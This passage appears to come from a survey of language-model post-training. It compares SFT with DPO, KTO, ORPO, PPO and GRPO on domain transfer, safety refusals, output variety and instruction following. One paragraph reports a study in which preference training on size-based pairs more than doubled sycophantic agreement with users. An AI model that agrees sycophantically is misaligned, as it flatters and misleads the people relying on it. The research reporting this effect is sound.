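A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews its uses in alignment, and *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) applies it to demonstrations. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for a reward whose best policy, under a KL penalty, makes the demonstrations most probable.

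One of their two algorithms trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations above the language model's own replies, then uses it to train the language model. The other is a general version of SPIN that needs no reward model and can generate new replies more often.

They argue that learning a reward makes the model less extreme than SFT does. Suppose a model gives three replies equal probability and the only demonstration shows the third. SFT eventually moves all the probability to that reply. If learned rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy gives the third reply 58% and the others 21% each. This difference depends on the limit on rewards. Without a limit, every policy that gives each reply some probability is the best policy for some reward, so the method has the same goal as SFT.

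Li, Li and colleagues found much smaller gains than Chen and colleagues did. Pythia-1.4B averaged 37.27 both before and after SFT, and at best 37.69 with their own SPIN-like algorithm. For the SFT version of Zephyr, two rounds of SPIN raised the average from 59.48 to 61.02, and the best setting of their own algorithm reached 61.03. Chen and colleagues had reported a gain of about 4 points from the same two rounds. They had also measured the same starting model at 58.14, a difference of 1.34 points, which is nearly as large as the gain Li, Li and colleagues found.

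There is better evidence that these methods change what a model learns from demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues trained models on only the better replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then measured the probability each model assigned to better and worse replies to new prompts. On average, the SFT model assigned higher probability to the worse replies, while models trained with either of their algorithms did the opposite. The algorithm with the separate reward model also produced higher-scoring answers than SFT, but that result is less convincing because the outside model that scored the answers was also used to select the 10,000 training examples.

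Together, these studies suggest that the loss function gives an advantage, but probably a modest one when the only rejected replies are the model's own.

### Pairs that no one judged

Geng and colleagues trained a model on comparisons between two replies, neither of which was a good demonstration. In the experiment with Tülu 3 described earlier, they used DPO on pairs of replies from two small models, always labeling the larger model's reply as better. This raised Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original preference data raised it to 63.0. Even pairs from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised it to 59.3, although the better of those two models averaged only 45.8.

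Geng and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO on replies from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. SFT helped only when the replies came from a model stronger than the one being trained. DPO on replies from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than SFT on replies from the 72-billion-parameter model. This comparison somewhat favors DPO, because they reported DPO's best result among several choices of rejected reply. The model being trained had also already gone through SFT on strong demonstrations, so it had less to gain from more of them.

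The better replies came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that they couldn't teach the model anything by themselves, and the worse ones came from the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

| Training | Average on eight benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the model's own replies | 62.7 |
| DPO, own replies better than the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's replies better than its own | 63.2 |

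The gain is small, but reversing the labels turned it into a loss, so the labels contained useful information. That information came from knowing which model was larger, not from judging the replies. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their main set of pairs, it agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average (62.9 instead of 63.4).

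They prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Suppose a student is right about 80% of the time and two teachers are right 60% and 53% of the time. Copying either teacher would make the student worse, but subtracting the worse teacher's advice from the better one's leaves a direction that points, on balance, toward the correct answer. In a problem with many dimensions, the remaining errors rarely line up with the student's own. A limited amount of training on the difference therefore makes the student more accurate, though too much would teach it the teachers' errors.

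Ettinger and colleagues used the same approach to train Olmo 3 Think, with Qwen3-32B writing the better replies and Qwen3-0.6B the worse ones. The SFT model they started from averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9, but more SFT on only the better replies lowered it to 64.5, and all ten scores fell.

The SFT result is surprising because Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on the same tests, far above the model trained on its replies. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen's replies were still worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. That is plausible, since they had checked many of the earlier demonstrations for correctness but not the new replies. The new training set was also much smaller than the original, which had over 2 million examples, so the model may have lost some of what it learned from the wider mixture. The result shows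 that these demonstrations had stopped helping, but better ones might still have worked.

The two replies also have to differ enough in quality. Geng and colleagues found that gains grew with the difference until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing replies from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with replies from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the model worse, possibly because DPO was making it less likely to produce replies that were better than its own. Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem when they updated an older set of GPT-judged pairs with replies from better models. They solved it by always including replies from weaker models and using the worst reply in each group as the rejected one.

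Pairs based on model size can make a model wordier, and they can also teach it whatever else distinguishes the two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RL. Training on only the size-based pairs produced a higher rate than training on only the GPT-judged ones.

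## Moving to a new domain: the measured losses

The comparisons so far mostly used test prompts similar to the training prompts. When the test prompts come from somewhere else, researchers often report the generalization gap between the source and target domains:

$$G = S_{\text{source}} - S_{\text{target}}$$

A model with a small gap between domains can still perform poorly. Suppose a model trained on laundry questions answers 90% of them well, and 60% of questions about bicycle chains. Its gap is 30 points. A model that answers 40% of each well has no gap, but it is worse on questions about bicycle chains.

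A large gap doesn't mean that training carried over badly, either. If one test is harder than the other, the base model already has a gap, $G_0$, before any fine-tuning. If training then adds $\Delta_{\text{source}}$ points on one test and $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ on the other, the new gap is

$$G = G_0 + \Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}$$

Training that adds 20 points on both tests leaves the gap exactly where it was, even though the whole improvement carried over.

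Learning theorists often use "generalization" more narrowly, to mean performance on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a generalization bound for RLHF that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and data that covers the relevant features well, and good coverage is doubtful when the domain changes.

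### Six methods and three changes of domain

Karouzos and colleagues compared how SFT and five kinds of preference training fare when the domain changes, using two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Three of the preference methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, learn from a fixed set of labeled replies. The other two are RLHF algorithms, so they train on new replies from the model itself. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used in its early work. The other is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far it scores above the group's average.

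Each test had a source domain with human preference labels and a target domain without them:

- **Summaries:** from informal Reddit posts, with 92,000 preference pairs, to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.
- **Answers:** from questions on the Reddit forum AskEngineers to questions on AskCulinary.
- **Refusals:** from requests for help with cybercrime to requests involving violence and physical harm.

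GPT-5-nano compared each summary or answer with a reference from the dataset. The refusal score is the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe.

The check of GPT-5-nano against human annotators covered only the engineering and cooking questions, and the annotators needed no expertise in either. The raw agreement of 62–80% includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.22 and 0.55 for the judge and each annotator. It averaged 0.25 to 0.30 among the annotators themselves, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, and they often disagreed. Random errors by the judge pull win rates toward 50%, which makes gaps look smaller.

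Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to judge summaries, but the earlier studies they rely on checked GPT-4 instead. No one compared GPT-5-nano's judgments of news summaries with human judgments, although the study's largest effects come from the news summary test.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned only on Reddit data. Every method below SFT in the table started from the SFT model.

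| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Gap | Gain over base, Reddit | Gain over base, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | | |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 16.0 | 19.3 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 36.1 | 35.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
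| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −0.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 17.6 | 42.8 |

The DPO model is the better choice for news summaries despite its larger gap, because it beat the reference summary on 58% of news articles, compared with 36% for the SFT model. The SFT model, trained only on demonstrations, generalizes better when measured by the gap alone.

The base model already scored 29 points lower on news articles than on Reddit posts. SFT on Reddit summaries narrowed this gap because the model improved more on news than on Reddit, even though it had not been trained to summarize news. SFT and DPO together added about 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so 94% of the improvement carried over to news.

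Karouzos and colleagues conclude instead that methods that learn from fixed replies are highly brittle and "fail to transfer without explicit target-domain adaptation". They contrast DPO's gap with GRPO's, which is about an eighth of the size. However, DPO, PPO and GRPO score within two points of one another on news articles, and GRPO's gap is smaller than DPO's because GRPO did much worse on Reddit posts. PPO has a negative gap because it undid all of SFT's gains on Reddit, a loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's known instability.

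They also cite a gap of 38.00 for KTO as further evidence of brittleness. That figure comes from a model that skipped SFT; with SFT first, KTO's gap was 29.96. Skipping SFT did much more harm on news than on Reddit:

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit, without SFT | Reddit, with SFT | News, without SFT | News, with SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 85.17 | 89.87 | 38.29 | 58.09 |
| KTO | 79.00 | 81.06 | 41.00 | 51.10 |
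| ORPO | 64.22 | 60.96 | 47.60 | 35.30 |

Without the demonstrations, DPO scored 5 points lower on Reddit and 20 points lower on news. Testing only on familiar prompts might therefore make the SFT stage seem barely worth running. ORPO did better without a separate SFT stage, perhaps because its loss already includes an SFT term.

Olmo 3 behaved differently. Its base model had almost no gap between Reddit (a 41.78% win rate) and news (39.14%), and SFT on Reddit summaries hardly changed either win rate. DPO after SFT made no difference on Reddit and added less than 3 points on news. Only ORPO helped much, raising the news win rate to 54.00%, but it also had the largest gap, 13.27 points.

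The ranking of methods on Llama therefore doesn't hold for Olmo 3, and some of the difference may come from the training runs themselves. When Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on news summaries instead, DPO on the same Reddit preferences raised its Reddit win rate from 39.58% to 91.00%. It is hard to see why DPO should help so much after SFT on news summaries but not at all after SFT on Reddit summaries, which match the test domain. The study reports one result per setting, without error bars, so a single unusual run could be mistaken for an effect of the method. Karouzos and colleagues also caution that larger models may generalize differently or forget less.

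### Earlier results with human raters

The Reddit preference pairs come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study of RLHF that tested the same move from Reddit to news. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained them with PPO against a reward model. On Reddit posts, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from an SFT model ten times its size.

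The models then summarized news articles with no training on news. Stiennon and colleagues report that the RLHF models generalized much better than the SFT models and that their summaries were nearly as good as the reference summaries. However, the reference summaries were a weak standard, because the same raters preferred an article's first three sentences to them. A comparison with T5, which had been fine-tuned on news summaries, is more informative. The largest RLHF model nearly matched T5 at similar summary lengths. Length matters because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, which explains about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage on Reddit.

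In both studies, PPO on Reddit preferences produced better news summaries than SFT on Reddit summaries alone, as judged by human raters in 2020 and by a model in 2026. But the PPO models had also received tens of thousands of human comparisons that the SFT models had not, so neither study compares the methods with equal amounts of human data.

Later papers most often build on a result from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained two base models on summarization and instruction following, and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with reference answers. RLHF generalized better than SFT to new inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. RLHF also greatly reduced the variety of the models' outputs.

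Llama-3.1-8B fits that pattern. On news articles, which are very different from Reddit posts, PPO's win rate was 24 points higher than SFT's. On cooking questions, which resemble engineering questions in format, it was 2 points lower. Olmo 3 fits less well, since PPO gained under 3 points on news and lost 6 on cooking.

### Engineers' answers to cooking questions

The gaps between engineering and cooking questions were small for every method. For Llama-3.1-8B, no gap exceeded about 8 points in either direction, and several models did better on cooking. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that people in both forums reward much the same qualities in an answer, such as clarity and directness.

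But the training had little effect on cooking answers, so a near-zero gap here is weak evidence that a skill carried over. The base Llama model won 61.37% of comparisons on cooking questions, compared with 60.08% after SFT on engineering answers and 61.45% after DPO on engineering preferences.

The judge may also have missed a difference in style. One user asked why recipes say to put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The base model answered that they flavor the gravy. A model trained with SFT and DPO on engineering data explained that the vegetables soak up fat, which could otherwise smoke or catch fire, and keep the bird from sticking to the pan. A cook might find the second answer strange, but the judge was asked only which response was more helpful.

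To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the judge new instructions to favor a professional culinary manner and common kitchen terms over technical jargon.

| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | Cooking win rate, standard judge | Cooking win rate, domain-aware judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering answers (SFT) | 60.08 | 57.06 |
| Engineering answers and preferences (SFT, then DPO) | 61.45 | 57.62 |
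| Both kinds of answers (SFT) | 60.68 | 60.24 |
| Cooking answers (SFT) | 64.94 | 61.45 |
| Cooking answers written by a stronger model (SFT) | 76.04 | 77.60 |

The models trained only on engineering data lost 3 to 4 points, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the small gaps partly reflect an insensitive judge. That may be true. The model trained on real cooking answers also lost 3.5 points, so the drop can't be due only to an engineering style. The new instructions may favor a polished, professional style over the way people write on Reddit.

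### Refusing a different kind of harm

A failure to generalize would matter most for refusals. A developer can't demonstrate a refusal for every harmful request, so a model has to refuse kinds of harmful requests that its training examples didn't cover.

SFT on replies to cybercrime requests gave safety scores of only 39% to 42% on requests involving violence. Karouzos and colleagues take this as confirmation that refusing cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to violence. But Llama's scores on the two kinds of request differed by only about 4 points, so it was safe on at most about 46% of the cybercrime requests. It had hardly learned to refuse, so there was little to transfer. Llama still scored about 40% on violence when the demonstrations also included replies to violent requests.

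The demonstrations were probably the problem. They came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which annotators marked which of two replies was safer, and the safer reply can still be harmful.

The result was very different when Karouzos and colleagues used better demonstrations. They had a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write replies to the violent requests, with instructions to decline firmly and suggest safe alternatives. After SFT on these replies, Olmo 3 scored 95.64% on violence and 99.78% on cybercrime, even though the new demonstrations didn't cover cybercrime. Refusal can evidently carry over from one kind of harm to another if the demonstrations contain refusals.

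Preference training had mixed effects. KTO without SFT raised Olmo 3's score on violence from 48.22% to 76.49% using only cybercrime labels. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences left Llama at 39.50% on violence. DPO removed much of the safety that Olmo 3 had learned from the stronger model's replies. When Karouzos and colleagues applied DPO to pairs containing those same replies, the violence score fell from 95.64% to 63.14%. KTO and ORPO on the same data kept it above 95%.

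Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reached a much more favorable view of preference training for safety. They started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions, then used several methods to train it on preferences covering both general instructions and harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered when it should have refused, as judged by Llama-3.1-70B. The safety preferences came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the table's other two datasets were new to all the models.

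| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only, no safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| SFT, choosing the best of 16 replies | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The very large difference between SFT and DPO on DataAdvisor doesn't show that demonstrations generalize poorly. As Janiak and colleagues acknowledge, the SFT model never saw a safety example, so PKU-SafeRLHF was as new to it as the other datasets. The model's error rates of 17% and 91% mean that the datasets differ greatly in difficulty for a model without safety training. To test how well demonstrations generalize, the study would have needed an SFT model trained on the safe replies from the pairs used for DPO.

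The methods below SFT in the table can be compared more directly, because all except best-of-16 trained the model on the same preferences. ORPO and DPO had fairly similar error rates on PKU-SafeRLHF, but on DataAdvisor ORPO's was about 50% and DPO's was under 3%. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT term in ORPO's loss caused this gap. The gap is some evidence that refusals transfer less well when a model learns them by imitation than when it learns them from comparisons, though the methods also used different learning rates and other settings. At the same low sampling temperature, the models refused at most about 2% of harmless requests, so none achieved its score by refusing everything.

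Using PPO's reward model to choose the best of 16 SFT replies barely helped. The reward model could evidently detect refusals, since PPO training with it made the model refuse nearly every DataAdvisor request. The SFT model probably wrote too few refusals to choose from.

The two studies disagree about whether training on PKU-SafeRLHF preferences makes a model safe in other domains. A likely explanation is that they used different training pairs. Janiak and colleagues included every kind of harm in the dataset, but only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply. Karouzos and colleagues used a single kind of harm and pairs labelled by which reply was safer.

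### Factual accuracy on new instructions

Janiak and colleagues also measured how often each model's answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer, on familiar instructions and two sets of new ones. In a third test, a classifier checked summaries of Reddit posts for unsupported claims. The researchers write that SFT had the weakest factual generalization, but the gaps they report, in percentage points, don't support this.

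| Training | AlpacaEval instructions | Multi-step instructions | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 14.1 | 0.3 | −6.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.6 | −1.6 | −4.9 |
| SFT, then KTO | 12.5 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 16.0 | 3.1 | −2.6 |
| SFT, then PPO | 17.3 | 1.7 | −7.0 |

PPO had the largest gap on AlpacaEval, and SFT's was in the middle. At a higher temperature, PPO's gap grew to 18.8 points, while SFT's stayed at about 14. The remark about SFT may refer to the scores rather than the gaps, since Janiak and colleagues find that DPO and KTO were the most accurate on new prompts. If so, the results resemble those for news summaries, where preference training raised the score in the new domain but did not reliably shrink the gap.

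The gaps for Reddit summaries are negative for every method, but they compare a language model judge's scores on instructions with a classifier's scores on summaries. Because the two scales are so different, the gaps show little about what a model lost or kept.

### Demonstrations from the new domain

If a model does badly in a new domain, the obvious remedy is to train it on demonstrations from that domain. Karouzos and colleagues tried this with SFT alone, using either the summaries in each dataset or summaries written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They call the second approach pseudo-labeling, because the stronger model (the teacher) replaces human annotators.

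| SFT data | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Olmo 3, Reddit | Olmo 3, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 | 43.09 | 39.04 |
| News summaries | 66.20 | 54.90 | 39.58 | 38.24 |
| Both | 61.56 | 57.31 | 41.50 | 40.40 |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.41 | 44.15 | not reported | not reported |
| Teacher's news summaries | 95.70 | 83.37 | 75.16 | 70.54 |

Adding news demonstrations to the Reddit demonstrations raised Llama's news win rate by 21 points and cut the gap from 23.50 to 4.25. It did almost nothing for Olmo 3, whose base model was already much better at news than Llama's.

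The teacher's news summaries had by far the largest effect on both models, and SFT alone was enough to produce it. Llama's news win rate was 83.37% after SFT. Further training with preference methods lowered it, to 78.50% for DPO on the same data, except in a smaller run with KTO, where it was marginally higher. The preference pairs ranked the teacher's summary above the dataset's original, so they added little to demonstrations that were already good.

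SFT needed surprisingly few examples. Training on about 29,000 of the teacher's news summaries, a tenth of the full set, gave a win rate of 83.68%, marginally higher than training on all of them. This fits LIMA's result that a model can learn a style from a small number of consistent examples.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the domain of the demonstrations. The teacher's Reddit summaries raised Llama's news win rate by 8 points, while its news summaries raised it by 47. But the news summaries also worked better on Reddit posts, with a win rate of 95.70% compared with 72.41% for the Reddit summaries. A match between training and test domains can't explain that advantage on Reddit. With the original summaries, too, SFT on news beat SFT on Reddit in both domains. News articles seem to be better training material for summarization in general, at least for Llama.

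These results also give a rough idea of transfer in the opposite direction, from news to Reddit, which the study didn't set out to test. Llama's SFT model trained on news scores 54.90% on news and 66.20% on Reddit, a gap of −11.30 points. The same method produces a gap of 23.50 points from Reddit to news, so much of the gap reflects how hard it is to beat the references in each dataset.

The size of the teacher's effect also depends on the judge. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's news summary to the dataset's reference summary 96.5% of the time. A student that copies the teacher will therefore do well with this judge. The raters in 2020 had also found the news references easy to beat. Human raters might well agree that the student's summaries are better, but they did not evaluate them.

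Demonstrations from the new domain can also be combined with preferences from the old one. After SFT on both Reddit and news summaries, DPO on Reddit preferences alone raised the news win rate from 57.31% to 68.50% for Llama and from 40.40% to 66.90% for Olmo 3. These were the best news results for either model without the teacher. Olmo 3's gap grew from 1.10 to 20.88 points, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as specialization in the source domain, but its news win rate also rose by 26.5 points. Replacing DPO with KTO or ORPO left Llama's news win rate about the same or slightly lower than after SFT.

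The order of the demonstrations mattered too. Llama won 56.40% of comparisons on news when SFT on news came before SFT on Reddit, but only 35.22% when the order was reversed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that learning the news style first provides a stable foundation, and that training on news last erodes the summarizing skill learned from Reddit. This explanation isn't very convincing, because a model trained only on news, which had no Reddit training to lose, scored 54.90%. It would be worth repeating the run before relying on the result.

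A better-supported suggestion is to run SFT on Reddit directly before DPO on Reddit preferences. Llama's news win rate was 56.82% when DPO directly followed SFT on news demonstrations, and 65.56% when a Reddit SFT stage was added between them. Rafailov and colleagues similarly fine-tune on the better replies before DPO.

### The cost in variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They converted each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average similarity between the vectors from one. A score of 0 means the summaries all have the same meaning.

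| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on Reddit data | Trained on the teacher's news summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |

With Reddit data, every form of preference training reduced variety, as Kirk and colleagues had found for RLHF, and PPO reduced it most. Karouzos and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning preserves variety holds only for the models trained on the teacher's summaries, where PPO and GRPO kept about three times as much variety as the other methods.

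SFT on the teacher's summaries reduced variety far more than any preference method did on Reddit data. A model trained only on demonstrations can therefore produce the most varied summaries or some of the least varied, depending on who wrote the demonstrations. SFT on a mixture of the original Reddit and news summaries gave 0.31.

Other studies find that the result depends on the measure of variety. Janiak and colleagues used a similar measure of meaning and found less variety after every method except ORPO, but when they averaged that measure with two others, the methods scored about the same. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

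Less variety isn't always a loss, because sixteen accurate summaries of the same article should mean much the same thing. Some of the Reddit-trained SFT model's variety may come from bad summaries, since its summaries beat the reference only 36% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues also found fewer contradictions among the summaries from models trained on the teacher's data.

Sameness across different articles is harder to defend. Models trained on the teacher's summaries often used a stock frame, opening with "The article discusses" and then covering what the author argues and what the article recommends. It appeared in summaries of pieces on food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football. By exact matching, about 10% of these models' summaries contained the frame, compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries and 0.2% of summaries from models trained on Reddit. The models learned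 the frame from the teacher, which used it in 10.5% of its summaries, and the SFT loss encourages them to match that rate.

A judge that sees one summary at a time can't notice such repetition, so the repetition doesn't lower the model's win rate. Karouzos and colleagues recommend the teacher's demonstrations where reliability matters most, and a mixture of original demonstrations from both domains for creative or open-ended work.

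## Learning the rule or the surface of the examples

Comparisons of summaries or cooking advice depend on the judge, but in games and mathematics a program can check the answers. Much of the evidence against SFT comes from such tasks. In the best-known study, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one version of a task, with either SFT or RL, and tested it on a version with a different rule or appearance. RL raised scores on the changed version, while SFT lowered them.

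### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king each count as 10, but in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt gives the new values, and every hand includes at least one of these cards.

In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city, choosing one action at a time. In training it turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it must use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images. Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance while keeping the rule the same. They trained on cards in black suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in cities around the world.

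Every run began with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after a first round of SFT. The researchers then trained the model further with either SFT or PPO, using equal compute. During RL and testing, a program checked each answer, and the model received the result and could try again, up to five times in the card game.

| What changed in the test | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
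| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text (single steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images (single steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Suit color, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The direction words had the largest effect. With so few possible actions, random guessing would score well above 1.3%, so the SFT model was probably still giving answers the new rule didn't allow.

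Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The test on new cities has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline means it completed two routes instead of three, although RL's rise to 14 is hard to dismiss. With image cards, SFT never got far above 30% even under the training rule, so that test shows a failure to learn the task more than a failure to generalize. The RL reward also penalized misreading the cards, while the SFT loss had no equivalent.

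In the text card game, RL's gain on the new values was 6.0 points when the model could make ten attempts but only 0.5 when it could make one. During RL, the model had practiced correcting itself after feedback, while the demonstrations showed only correct first answers.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more realistic tasks. As Lin and colleagues summarize, models trained on mathematics with RL also improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that involve little reasoning. SFT on mathematics often made models worse at the tasks that involve little reasoning.

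The SFT loss itself may not be the cause of the memorization. The demonstrations might have been too uniform, the training too short, the solutions too poor, the model too weak or the dataset too small. Chu and colleagues tested one alternative by adding demonstrations that included errors and the checker's feedback. Accuracy under the new card values still fell, and they concluded that the cause was the nature of SFT rather than the data. But the jack, queen and king counted as 10 in all those demonstrations, so the model never trained on varied card values, which were the one thing the test changed.

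### An instruction that never changes

Suppose every laundry demonstration includes the instruction "Give temperatures in Celsius", and the experts always comply. A model that follows the instruction and a model that always writes Celsius can have the same loss. They differ only when someone asks for Fahrenheit, which no demonstration covers.

Lin and colleagues suspected this was why the SFT models failed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each with the best move found by a search program. The commands in training were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt gave each direction a new name, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

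Both models solved over 90% of puzzles with the familiar commands and none with the new ones. During training, success with new commands typically rose briefly and then collapsed. A model could fail this way either because it can no longer play or because it plays well but keeps using the familiar commands.

To find out which, the researchers built a "fake environment" in which they told the model to use the new commands, but the game accepted only the old ones. A model could therefore win only by ignoring its instructions. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. They had learned both to play Sokoban and to ignore the line about commands.

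Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a model that wins 93% of its games has learned something more useful than that, so "memorizes" is a poor description. The card game is easier to memorize, because it has only 1,820 possible combinations of four card ranks and the full training set has 800,000 demonstrations. In that game Llama still ignored the new values almost completely, while Qwen partly followed them, solving about a quarter of the hands when the picture cards counted as 5 or 7.

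The remedy was to vary the instruction. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words and told the model which direction each one meant. A model can't predict the expert's next word without using the instruction, so the SFT loss now favors using it.

| Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, trained on | Familiar commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Fake environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
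| Moves | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Moves, varied commands | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Reasoning and moves | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| Reasoning and moves, varied commands | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| RL, fixed commands | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

Varying the commands in the training data, without changing the loss, raised the success rate on new commands from zero to between 84% and 92%. This is strong evidence that SFT can teach a model to follow a changed instruction.

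The collapse late in training also affects how to read the original comparison. Chu and colleagues estimate that an $N$-parameter model needs $6N$ operations per training token, and that RL spends a further $2N$ operations on each token it processes while generating attempts. In the card game they put the number of such tokens at about six per training token. Equal computation after the starting checkpoint then means

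$$6N D_{\mathrm{SFT}} = 6N D_{\mathrm{RL}} + 2N \cdot 6 D_{\mathrm{RL}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{\mathrm{SFT}} = 3 D_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The SFT model therefore trained on three times as many tokens, all with the same fixed rule. If longer training on a fixed instruction makes a model ignore it, matching computation put SFT at a disadvantage.

When the instruction is fixed, RL doesn't directly train the model to read it either, because a model that ignores it gets the same reward. RL still did much better than SFT on moves alone, perhaps because it changes the starting model less.

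### Why varied instructions were not enough for the cards

Lin and colleagues write that prompt diversity resolves the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but their own results for the card game don't fully support this. They trained with many values for the picture cards, and their tests included the original one, in which these cards count as 11, 12 and 13.

| Llama-3.1-8B on the card game, trained on | All count as 10 (familiar) | All count as 5 | Count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
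| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers, varied values | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning and answers | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Reasoning and answers, varied values | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL, fixed values | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied values helped a lot when the cards counted as 5, but accuracy on the original test reached only 6%. That test requires the model both to notice the new rule and to do arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. Varied instructions get the model to notice the rule but don't solve the problem of unfamiliar numbers.

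Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations solved most of the second problem, raising accuracy on the original test to 86% even though the card values in training never varied. A chain of thought shows the steps of a search, including the combinations that didn't work, while a formula alone shows only the result. Reasoning also helped in Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, raising Qwen's success from 35% to 57%.

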